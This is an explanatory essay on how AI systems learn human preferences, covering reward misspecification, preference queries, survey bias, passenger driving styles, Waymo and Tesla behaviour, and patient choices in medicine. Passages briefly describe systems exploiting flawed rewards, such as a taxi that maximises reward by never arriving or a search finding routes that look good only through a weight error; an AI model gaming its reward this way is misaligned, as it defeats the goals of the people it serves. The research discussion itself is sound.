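The airport passenger took the ring road instead of the back streets, which shows only that avoiding a turn is worth more than about 13 seconds to her. Suppose the true figure is 30 seconds and the system has learned 60. It still chooses the ring road, so she doesn't notice the error. Then a tunnel opens, creating a 49-minute route with no turns. At 30 seconds per turn, the ring road is equivalent to 47 minutes, so she would still prefer it. At 60 seconds per turn, it is equivalent to 50, so the system sends her through the tunnel and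 she loses the equivalent of two minutes.

A system can have the same problem without any new roads if it searches harder. The wrong weight does no harm when the system compares only two familiar routes, but if it searches the whole map, it may find a very long route with hardly any turns that looks good only because of the error. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found abrupt failures of this kind as systems became more capable. It studied rewards with known faults, but a learned reward with the wrong weights could fail in the same way.

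Skalse and Abate describe a distance between two reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all behaviour the same way and 1 when they rank it in opposite ways. However hard a system optimises the learned reward, its loss under the true reward is at most proportional to this distance. But the distance depends on the environment, so two rewards can be close on today's roads and far apart after the tunnel opens, and the limit has to be recalculated. In practice nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require knowing the true reward.

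Learned rewards can lose accuracy in a new place. In a Google study, Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region and tested it on trips from other regions. The models were less accurate on those trips than on trips from their own region, and the researchers took this as a sign that preferences differ between places.

Preferences may well differ between cities, but the test can't separate them from other local differences. A model may have learned that a certain type of road is slower in Cairo than its map category suggests, which would be a fact about the roads and wouldn't help in Cologne. Corrections to individual segments, such as the one for the open gate in Nottingham, are no use in another city. A better test of preferences would follow the same drivers from one city to another, although those drivers would also have to learn the new roads.

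Google can largely avoid the problem because it has trips from almost everywhere and can train a model for each region. Barnes and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, sharing more information between regions might bring little benefit. A hospital with a new drug or a factory with a new machine has no such records.

Economists who assess untried policies also need preferences that carry over. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for economists to learn from past changes, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what car owners wanted from their choices under the high tax and calculated what they would do under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. These predictions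 depend on having separated people's preferences from the effects of the old tax. McFadden's BART forecast shows that such predictions can be accurate for a total even when some of the reasons behind them are wrong.

A system can also keep several explanations open instead of committing to one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning how probable different rewards are. A system using it can then choose actions that do reasonably well under most of those rewards, or ask for a new demonstration in the situation where it would learn most. For the airport passenger, it would treat both 30 and 60 seconds per turn as possible and ask for a demonstration of a trip where the tunnel was an option.

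Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on small grids, a simulated highway and video games, including two Atari games that it learned from the screen images alone. The method still assumes that people follow the noisy-choice model, so its uncertainty covers only the rewards that this model allows. If a driver avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed, the method could assign an increasingly high probability to her disliking the road.

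## Does asking people work better than watching them?

A driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed could give that reason in seconds if a system asked her. A system can also ask about roads that don't exist yet and rides nobody has taken.

Asking people seems to work best after watching them briefly. In one simulated driving task, a demonstration followed by 10 questions taught a system as much as 30 questions alone. But survey answers often differ from real choices, and a system that pools the answers of people who disagree can choose the ride that is worse for them overall.

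### Picking one of two drives

Most people can say which of two drives they would rather take, though few could score a drive out of 100. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues built a system that learns from such comparisons (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2017). It generates two trajectories for a simulated car among other moving vehicles, and a person picks one.

To learn from the answer, the system needs a rule for how people pick. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the noisy-choice model with only two options:

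P(A over B) = exp(value of A) / (exp(value of A) + exp(value of B)).

If drive A is worth 2 units more to a passenger than drive B, she picks it 88% of the time.

Suppose the system knows that a jolt bothers a passenger as much as either one or three extra minutes of travel, and considers the two equally likely. It shows her a 20-minute drive with 4 jolts and a 24-minute drive with 2. The rougher drive is better for her at one minute per jolt (24 weighted minutes against 26), and the smoother one is better at three (30 against 32). If each weighted minute is worth one unit, she would pick the smoother drive 12% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. If she picks it, the system's probability that a jolt is worth three minutes rises from 50% to 88%.

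### Choosing the next question

A system that asks questions at random wastes many of them on pairs where the answer is obvious. Sadigh and her co-authors chose questions using a rule called *volume removal*. After each answer, the system multiplies the probability of every possible set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would answer that way. The rule picks the question expected to remove the most probability, whichever answer the person gives. In simulated driving, Sadigh and her co-authors found that a system using this rule learned faster than systems that did not choose their questions.

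Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the rule always gives the highest possible score to a question offering two identical drives. Everyone picks each drive half the time, so either answer halves the probability of every set of weights. The rule counts this as removing half the total probability, even though the sets are as likely relative to each other as before. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at a useful one before reaching one with identical drives.

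Bıyık and colleagues instead chose questions by *information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty that would remain if the system knew her weights.

The second term is large when she can hardly tell the options apart, because then even perfect knowledge of her weights would not predict her answer. For the passenger and her jolts, the two rules compare like this:

| Question | Share of probability removed | Information gain (bits) |
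|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 50% | 0 |
| 20 minutes with 4 jolts, or 24 minutes with 2 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 20 minutes with 8 jolts, or 28 minutes with 4 | 50% | 0.87 |

The third question is the most informative because it is the easiest. Whichever weight is right, one drive is better for her by four weighted minutes instead of two, so she will rarely pick the wrong one. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Volume removal might lead it to ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could answer. In their tests, people found the information-gain questions easier, and simulated robots learned faster from them. The researchers also worked out when the robot should stop asking, which is when the next answer is worth less than the effort of giving it.

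Another problem was the wait between questions. Sadigh's original method could take up to three minutes to generate the next one, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*. Her group later produced questions in batches, which made the process 15 to 50 times faster. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) explains that the system cannot use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question, so it may need more questions in total, but people spend much less time waiting.

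### Starting with a demonstration

A comparison gives the system at most one bit of information, while a single recorded drive shows speed, following distance and lane position. But the drive may be a poor guide to what the person wants, especially if she finds the controls difficult or wouldn't want a machine to drive the way she does.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines watching people with asking them. The system uses a demonstration to estimate which weights are plausible, then asks comparison questions to narrow them down. The researchers tested it with simulated people whose true weights they knew. After one demonstration and 10 questions, it had learned the weights as well as a system that asked 30 questions without a demonstration. The system without a demonstration needed 35 questions for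 landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving a robot arm.

More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they made the system too confident in the wrong weights.

In a test with a real robot arm, 15 people trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The task was to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. About 80% preferred how the arm behaved after the combined training. After training on demonstrations alone, the arm often didn't reach for the goal. It had learned too large a penalty for going near the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test layouts than it had in training. This is the failure from the previous section, where a wrong weight does no harm until the conditions change. Palan and colleagues suspect that comparisons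 are less prone to it, but did not test this rigorously.

The participants did not find the combined system easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and some people could not tell what a question was meant to ask.

Later work still began with demonstrations but changed the questions that followed. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) argues that a system should learn from the demonstrations first and only then ask people to make the comparisons it has chosen. *APReL* (2021), a software library, collects several methods for choosing questions, some of which ask people to pick the best of several trajectories. It also lists newer methods for preferences that change over time or that a weighted sum cannot describe.

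### When passengers disagree

A taxi company might pool its passengers' answers to choose one driving style for everyone. Suppose 60% of them slightly prefer a brisk ride, by 1 unit, and 40% strongly prefer a gentle one, by 5 units. If nobody makes a mistake, brisk wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then makes brisk better by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.4 units. But on average the passengers would be better off with the gentle ride, by

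0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

The model gets this wrong because each answer shows which ride a passenger prefers but not how strongly. It would get it right if passengers made mistakes as often as the formula assumes. Those who slightly prefer brisk would then pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer gentle would pick gentle 99% of the time. Brisk would win only 44% of the comparisons, so the model would put gentle first. All of this assumes that one unit means the same to every passenger, which comparisons cannot establish.

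Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the learner's data. Here the hidden context is which passenger is answering, but it could also be the day of the week or how someone understood the instructions. Their example is a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on everyone's answers would mention the grants less often, which would spare most users a minor annoyance but seriously harm the few who need the money.

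They proved that with unlimited answers and every pair compared equally often, the fitted model ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This rule can behave strangely. Suppose the company adds a third, crawling ride. The brisk group ranks the rides brisk, gentle, crawling, and the gentle group ranks them gentle, crawling, brisk. The first column of results shows how often each ride wins if everyone is honest, and the second shows how often each wins if the brisk group pretends to prefer crawling to gentle.

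| Ride | Average wins, honest answers | Average wins, brisk group lies |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 70% | 40% |
| Crawling | 20% | 50% |

Adding a ride that everyone considers worse than the gentle one moves the gentle ride into first place, although no passenger has changed her mind about whether she prefers brisk or gentle. The passengers who prefer the brisk ride can return it to first place by lying in the survey. A company's choice of driving style could therefore depend on which other rides it happened to include, and on whether passengers had worked out how it would use their answers.

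A model fitted to pooled answers usually ranks the options by average welfare if people's individual differences are spread in the same way for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many answers it has. A method could recover it from numerical ratings, but it would then give the most weight to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn can also be dangerous.

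As a partial remedy, they had the model learn a range of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, where some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary model trained only on the helpfulness judgments picked the reply raters found more helpful 72.6% of the time. But on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, it scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52% of the time.

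An ordinary model trained on both sets of answers made this mistake in 25% of cases. One version of the new method cut the figure to 13% by giving each reply a score near the bottom of its range, so that a reply some raters would strongly object to scored badly. Without this cautious scoring, the same version made the mistake in 32% of cases. The cautious version agreed with raters about helpfulness 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

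If the system knows who is answering, it can learn separate weights for each person. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this with both comparisons and demonstrations in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method separately learns how well each action serves a value and how much weight each simulated traveller gives that value. They tested it on route choices in a simulation based on Shanghai's roads, where the values were correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. For example, if the shortest route usually also burns the least fuel, choosing it doesn't show whether a traveller cares about distance or fuel.

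### Do people do what they say they would?

Asking a passenger questions can reveal more than having her choose between two simulated drives. A language model could ask why she picked the smoother drive and learn that she reads on the way to work, which may not be on any engineer's list of attributes. But the system then depends on what she says, and people's survey answers don't always match their real choices, a gap economists call *hypothetical bias*.

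*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared what people said they would choose with what they actually chose. Only two of the 14 transport studies found no significant bias, and neither of those involved money. In one laboratory experiment, people made the same choices about unexpected waiting twice, once hypothetically and once with real waits and payments. The value of time in the hypothetical version was 70% of its value in the real one. If the same gap held for a taxi ride, a passenger whose answers implied that an hour was worth $14 would actually pay $20 to save it.

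People usually exaggerate what they would pay. Earlier reviews, mostly of surveys that asked for the amount directly, found that hypothetical bias changed the estimates by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.13. But surveys often understate the value of travel time, as in the waiting experiment. One of the first transport studies also found that drivers in the United States who paid to avoid rush-hour congestion valued their time much more highly on the road than in surveys. Yet an Australian study found that surveys overstated the value of time on public transport. A system therefore can't correct its users' answers by multiplying them all by the same number.

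The results for health are better. Seven of the ten studies found little or no bias, on subjects such as methods of diagnosis, medicines and hip protectors for older people. *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015), another of the ten, compared parents' survey answers about vaccinating their newborns against hepatitis B with what they then did. According to Haghani and colleagues, such surveys predict who will accept an offer better than who will refuse it. All ten health studies compared each person's answers with the same person's choices. Researchers have found less bias with this design in environmental surveys, possibly because people try to be consistent. The better results for health may therefore come partly from the studies' design.

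Surveys are often better at measuring trade-offs than at predicting whether people will buy at all. In experiments with beef steaks and salmon, people overstated how much they would pay in total, but their answers were about right on how much they valued one feature relative to another. Surveys can therefore be useful to a system that only needs relative weights. This finding is less reassuring in transport, where the value of an hour is itself a trade-off between time and money.

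Experience can also change what people want. In a study of consumers' preferences for socially responsible companies, a survey very accurately predicted the first market shares but not how those shares later changed. In an experiment on food, information about health risks had more influence on hypothetical choices, while information about taste had more influence when people had to buy and eat the food. A passenger comparing two drives on a screen may similarly think more about safety than about whether the ride would make her feel sick.

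### Judging a short clip

Drives are long, so researchers often show people short clips. Most learning methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would surely prefer the second.

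Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They measure this by *regret*, which is how much the decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward in the clip + best total possible from the end).

Suppose a taxi is five minutes from the airport and loses one point each minute. In one two-minute clip it drives towards the airport, and in another it drives away. Both clips score −2 points, so a method that counts only reward rates them as equally good. The first clip leaves the taxi three minutes away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second leaves it seven minutes away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

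To test the idea, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Fifty people then made 1,812 comparisons between short clips. The regret model predicted their answers better, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people chose, so even the regret model left most of the variation unexplained.

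When the researchers divided the data into sets of roughly 18 to 91 answers, the regret model learned a reward that led to near-perfect driving more often than the other model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always did. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the task.

If the learner assumes that people compare clips by counting reward, their answers can also fail to show whether the taxi should finish its trip. Adding two points to every minute doesn't change the difference between two clips of the same length, so the new rewards fit the answers just as well. But each minute on the road now earns a point instead of losing one, so the taxi gets the most reward by never arriving. In the delivery game, the reward model did extremely badly until the researchers added a fix for this.

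Researchers can also try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game and taught everyone the same scoring rules. They showed some people each clip's reward or regret, trained others to calculate one of the two, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Showing the figures and training people both clearly moved answers towards the intended model. Changing the wording had a significant effect only in some cases.

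People trained to count reward gave answers that fitted the reward model better, but the system learned comparatively poor rewards from them. In a new game with a spaceship, these people kept counting reward, while those who had learned to judge by regret answered no differently from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired, because regret is harder to work out.

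Everyone in these experiments knew the same scoring rules, so the differences came from how the researchers asked. People may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

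## How do passengers want to be driven?

In several experiments, people preferred a gentler ride than the one they give themselves, and many did not recognise their own driving when a car copied it. Yet most research on learning driving styles from demonstrations, in which a car records how a person drives and then copies her, has assumed that she would like the result. The corrections people make during a ride may be a better guide to how they want to be driven. Neither their driving nor their corrections show what people outside the car want.

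### A car that drives like its owner

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption that passengers want a car to drive as they do. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile simulated track, merging onto an expressway, changing lanes around slow cars and turning at traffic lights. In a later session, they sat as passengers while simulated cars repeated some of these manoeuvres in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and, without their knowing, their own. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles in the steering to stop students from recognising their own drives.

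Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four test situations. Overall, their favourite styles were significantly more defensive than their own driving, with larger gaps, earlier braking and slower turns. Yet in each situation 80–93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, though 46–67% failed to identify their own style.

The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four situations. In one of the other two, a lane change, several students had left more room than the "defensive" car did, but preferred the car's smaller gap. One of them, not realising the drive was their own, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

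The participants were 15 students, most of them under 25, so they cannot represent drivers in general. They watched a projection screen in a room that did not move, so nobody felt the braking. They could choose only among four driving styles, so their choices show which of the four they preferred rather than the style they wanted. The statistical test also treated about 60 choices by the same 15 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

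*Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* reports a larger survey with similar results. Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Each answer scored 0 if cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive. People's own driving averaged 0.482, and the driving they expected from the car averaged 0.381. The difference was not significant among those who said they trusted AI or self-driving cars, so people may want a gentler car partly because of a distrust that fades with experience. The survey measured stated preferences, and most respondents had presumably never ridden in a self-driving car.

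In a simulator study at the German Aerospace Center, 14 people who could adjust an automated car's driving style settled on lower speeds, smoother acceleration and larger gaps than in their own driving (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*).

Results from a real motorway partly contradict this. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, recorded 42 Mercedes-Benz employees driving near Stuttgart, then had them ride the same route in a cautious automated car that kept to the speed limits, with a safety driver who sometimes took over. People who drove much like the car rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who normally drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. If everyone wanted a gentler ride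 than their own, the second group should have been at least as comfortable as the first. Perhaps they wanted a slightly gentler car and got one that was far too gentle. Even so, 26 of the 42 named the car's style as one they would want.

Vasile and colleagues also asked participants to spend half of their own drive demonstrating how they would like an automated car to behave. They drove almost the same way as before, with an average aggressiveness of 0.36 compared with 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. They may already have been driving as they wished to be driven. But they also thought that a passenger would find their driving sportier than they did, so they may have been unable to demonstrate, while driving, a style they would enjoy as passengers.

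This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) even when it works perfectly. IRL can recover how a driver trades speed against smoothness when she knows she is about to brake. As a passenger, she doesn't know when the car will brake, and the same braking may bother her more. Basu and colleagues suggest learning how much the way people want to be driven differs from the way they drive, which requires evidence other than demonstrations.

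### What a passenger feels

Passengers feel changes in speed and direction rather than speed itself. These changes are called acceleration, which includes braking. In a bend, the sideways acceleration equals the speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes. If a car takes half a second to reach a braking rate of 3 m/s², the jerk is 6 m/s³. If it takes two seconds, the jerk is 1.5 m/s³ and the passenger has time to brace herself.

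The international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, limits automatic braking at higher speeds to an average of 3.5 m/s² and jerk to 2.5 m/s³. For vibration, ISO 2631-1 classes a weighted average acceleration below about 0.3 m/s² as not uncomfortable and one above 2 m/s² as extremely uncomfortable. Engineers can start from these figures, but people's tolerance varies.

Motion sickness comes from slower movements, roughly between 0.1 and 0.5 cycles per second. Research done largely on vertical motion, as on ships, found that people are most sensitive at about 0.2, or one cycle every five seconds. A car that keeps gently speeding up and slowing down in traffic could therefore make passengers sick without jolting them, and a reward that penalised only jerk would not prevent this.

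The gap to the car in front also matters to passengers. Engineers usually measure it in seconds, by dividing the distance by the speed. The Mercedes kept a gap of one to two seconds, which at 130 km/h is 36 to 72 metres. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people experienced a calm and a dynamic driving style in a simulator, and their discomfort was greatest when the dynamic car met a crossing pedestrian. Expectations also played a part, as one participant who had heard that the car might behave differently found a run more aggressive than an identical earlier one. Software that analysed people's faces did not detect when they felt unsafe, so a car can't rely on passengers' expressions to detect discomfort.

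A gentler ride adds only a few seconds per stop. A car that brakes from speed v to a halt and speeds up again, both at a rate a, loses v/a seconds compared with driving past at a constant v, not counting the time spent standing still. From 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a brisk car that brakes and accelerates at 3 m/s² loses 4.6 seconds and a gentle one at 1.5 m/s² loses 9.3, a difference of about 4.6 seconds before rounding.

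Now suppose both cars take a right-angled bend with a radius of 15 metres. If the brisk car allows a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it can take the bend at 28 km/h. The gentle car allows 2 m/s² and takes it at 20 km/h. Including the slowing down and speeding up, it loses another 3.75 seconds. For a trip with ten stops and ten bends, the total is

10 × 4.6 + 10 × 3.75 ≈ 84 seconds,

which is worth about 51 cents at the US rate of $21.80 an hour. The real loss may be smaller, because a car that arrives early at a red light only waits longer. Following two seconds behind another car instead of one delays the passenger by a single second over the whole trip, unless other drivers keep moving into the gap.

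Gentle drivers can lose much more time than this. In *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025), a brusque driver covered one section of road in 300 seconds, while a gentler driver in the same car took 400. At about four seconds per stop or bend, a 100-second difference would require about 25 stops or bends, so the gentler driver was probably also slower on the open road. A passenger who wants smooth braking might not want to travel more slowly between stops and bends.

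### Learning from corrections

Drivers often override cruise control when they dislike its speed. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), a study by Porsche and several universities, used these corrections to personalise a system that adjusts a car's speed for bends and speed limits. Earlier research had found that drivers who correct the car at one bend don't always do so at similar bends, so the system learns a separate speed for each place.

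When the driver presses a pedal, the program applies the change somewhat earlier on the next drive and averages her speed with its own, because people tend to react late and then overdo it. If the planned speed was 80 km/h and she pushed it to 90, the program plans 85 next time. If she pushes it to 90 again, the program then plans 87.5. When she changes the set speed with the control lever instead, the program uses her chosen speed directly.

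Forty-three people tested the system in a moving simulator. Each drove the same 4.5 km country road several times, first with the ordinary version and then with the one that learns.

| Average result | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with a correction | 54.68% | 22.97% |

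Most work on personalised driving checks only how closely a program imitates the driver. In this study, people rode with the result and then judged it, which is a better test of whether they endorse it. But everyone tried the learning system second, when they knew the road and the simulator better, and the session lasted only an hour. The study doesn't show whether they would still like the system after a month, or on a road where they had never corrected the car.

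Six people were less satisfied with the learning system overall. Several participants who preferred its speeds still rated it lower overall because it did not explain what it was doing. It also learned from accidental corrections, which drivers found irritating to undo.

Other systems take instructions in words. *Drive My Way* (2026) presents a model that learns a person's long-term preferences and adapts when asked for a more conservative or aggressive drive. People who watched short clips judged that its driving matched the instructions better than that of two other models. This shows that the model can adjust its driving to fit a word like "aggressive", but the viewers did not judge whether they would enjoy the ride.

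Developers also use human judgement to decide what counts as good driving for everyone. Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, about 12 hours in total. "End-to-end" means that a single model turns camera images into a planned path. Human raters scored possible trajectories from 0 to 10, and a model's plan scores well if it is close to one they rated highly. The more usual measure is distance from the recorded driver's path, which would penalise a model for passing an obstacle on the left when the driver had passed it just as safely on the right. But the raters were not in the car, so a high score may not mean a comfortable ride.

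*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) asked people to compare pairs of driving behaviours, give a reason and say how confident they were. Confidence does not show how much the choice matters to someone, because she can be quite sure which ride she prefers but hardly care which one she gets.

### Assertive Waymos and "Mad Max" Teslas

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has changed how its cars drive for all its passengers. According to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". For instance, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company could not have expanded in San Francisco without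 the change.

One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown because they got stuck, but now finds them at least as agile as Uber drivers. A pedestrian was less pleased when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. He preferred the cars when they followed the rules strictly. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the new driving style.

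By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November, *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that software fixes had not resolved some of the problems. The ride can also be rough. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking has injured test drivers at Waymo and its competitor Zoox, and that some needed months off work.

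Tesla lets the driver choose a driving style. In October 2025 it added a slow profile called "Sloth" and a fast one called "Mad Max" (Insurance Business, *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*). Tesla promised that Mad Max would have "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" profile (Engadget, *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*). Because Mad Max combines the two, choosing it doesn't show whether a driver wants to go faster or just dislikes being stuck behind slower vehicles.

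Some drivers reported on social media that Teslas in "Mad Max" mode could exceed the speed limit, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information. The agency said the human behind the wheel remains "fully responsible", according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Earlier that month, it had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, based on 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

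In September 2026 a Belgian road-safety group reported that Tesla's system had exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels. The car also tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). In October NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The agency's answer about Mad Max doesn't help much here, because a robotaxi passenger isn't driving.

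### People outside the car

Suppose a passenger would pay 20 cents for her car to squeeze past a pedestrian instead of waiting, and the pedestrian would pay 50 cents for the car to wait. The passenger's choices and ratings reveal only her own preference, not the pedestrian's. A system that learned her preferences perfectly would squeeze past every time, although she and the pedestrian together would be better off if it waited.

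Other people's reactions can even make an assertive driving style look better than it is. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove near automated cars that behaved in different ways. Of the 13 who described their reactions, seven said they became more cautious, for example by keeping their distance or letting the other car go first, while five said they took the initiative. If drivers give way because a car seems reckless, its trips get shorter and its passengers are pleased. A system that learned from trip times and passenger ratings would count the other drivers' caution as a success.

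A very timid car isn't ideal for other road users either. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) advised against yielding unnecessarily where it would confuse or unsettle passengers, and others pointed out that smooth driving helps people outside interpret what the car is doing. To find out how much assertiveness pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers would accept, researchers would have to ask them or measure how often they brake, step back or give up their turn.

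Personalisation makes this more pressing. Porsche's ordinary system never plans to exceed the speed limit, but the learning version can if the driver has pushed it above the limit before. A driver who always speeds through the same village could teach her car to do so automatically, and the people who live there can't use the pedals to correct it as she can.

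## Can AI learn what patients want?

Medical systems get much less feedback about what people want than cars do. A passenger who dislikes how her car brakes can press a pedal, or take a different taxi the next day. A patient usually has an operation only once and never learns how she would have fared without it, and some patients are unconscious when someone has to decide.

So far, software has predicted patients' choices about as well as their relatives do, and sometimes slightly better, but relatives guess wrong about a third of the time. Most systems trained on hospital records were designed to learn how to keep patients alive or how doctors behave, not what patients want.

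### Longer life or better life?

Survival is easy to count and nearly everyone wants it, so it is a sensible first goal. But many patients would give up some years of life for a better quality of life. Health economists measure how many with a method called *time trade-off*. They ask patients how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with a certain condition. If a patient answers six, her quality rating for the condition is 0.6. Multiplying years by this rating gives *quality-adjusted life years*.

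Suppose treatment A would give her 10 years at a quality of 0.6, and treatment B would give her 7 years at 0.95:

A: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0
B: 7 × 0.95 = 6.65

A system that maximised survival would recommend A, although B is better for her. A would be better only if she rated life under it above 0.665 (6.65 / 10). Her rating is only 0.065 lower, so a small error in measuring it could lead a system that uses her rating to recommend A.

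The multiplication also treats every year as equally valuable. A woman who wants to live eight more years to see her granddaughter finish school might choose A even at 0.6. That event needs its own entry, like the missed flight in the airport example.

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, studied the choice between living longer and keeping normal speech. For one stage of throat cancer, about 60% of patients survived three years if surgeons removed the larynx, but they lost their normal speech. Radiotherapy preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40% survived that long. The researchers interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 business managers, all healthy, and calculated that about 20% would choose radiotherapy to keep their voices.

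A rough calculation shows how much those people must have valued speech. If they cared only about keeping their voice and surviving three years, and radiotherapy gave a 35% chance of surviving that long, they would choose it only if they valued life without normal speech at less than about 58% (0.35 / 0.60) of life with it.

In *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the same journal, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of the volunteers had cancer. But *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* asked patients time trade-off questions and got a similar figure, with 20% willing to accept a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. The answers of the health professionals in the study were much further from the patients' than the volunteers' were, as 46% of the professionals thought their patients would make that trade.

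### The silent misdiagnosis

With breast cancer, doctors have made the opposite mistake. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would rate living as long as possible a top priority, but only 59% did. Doctors also thought 71% of breast cancer patients would give top priority to keeping the breast, but only 7% did. Because doctors can put too much weight on survival for one disease and too little for another, a system could not correct their guesses by shifting them all the same way.

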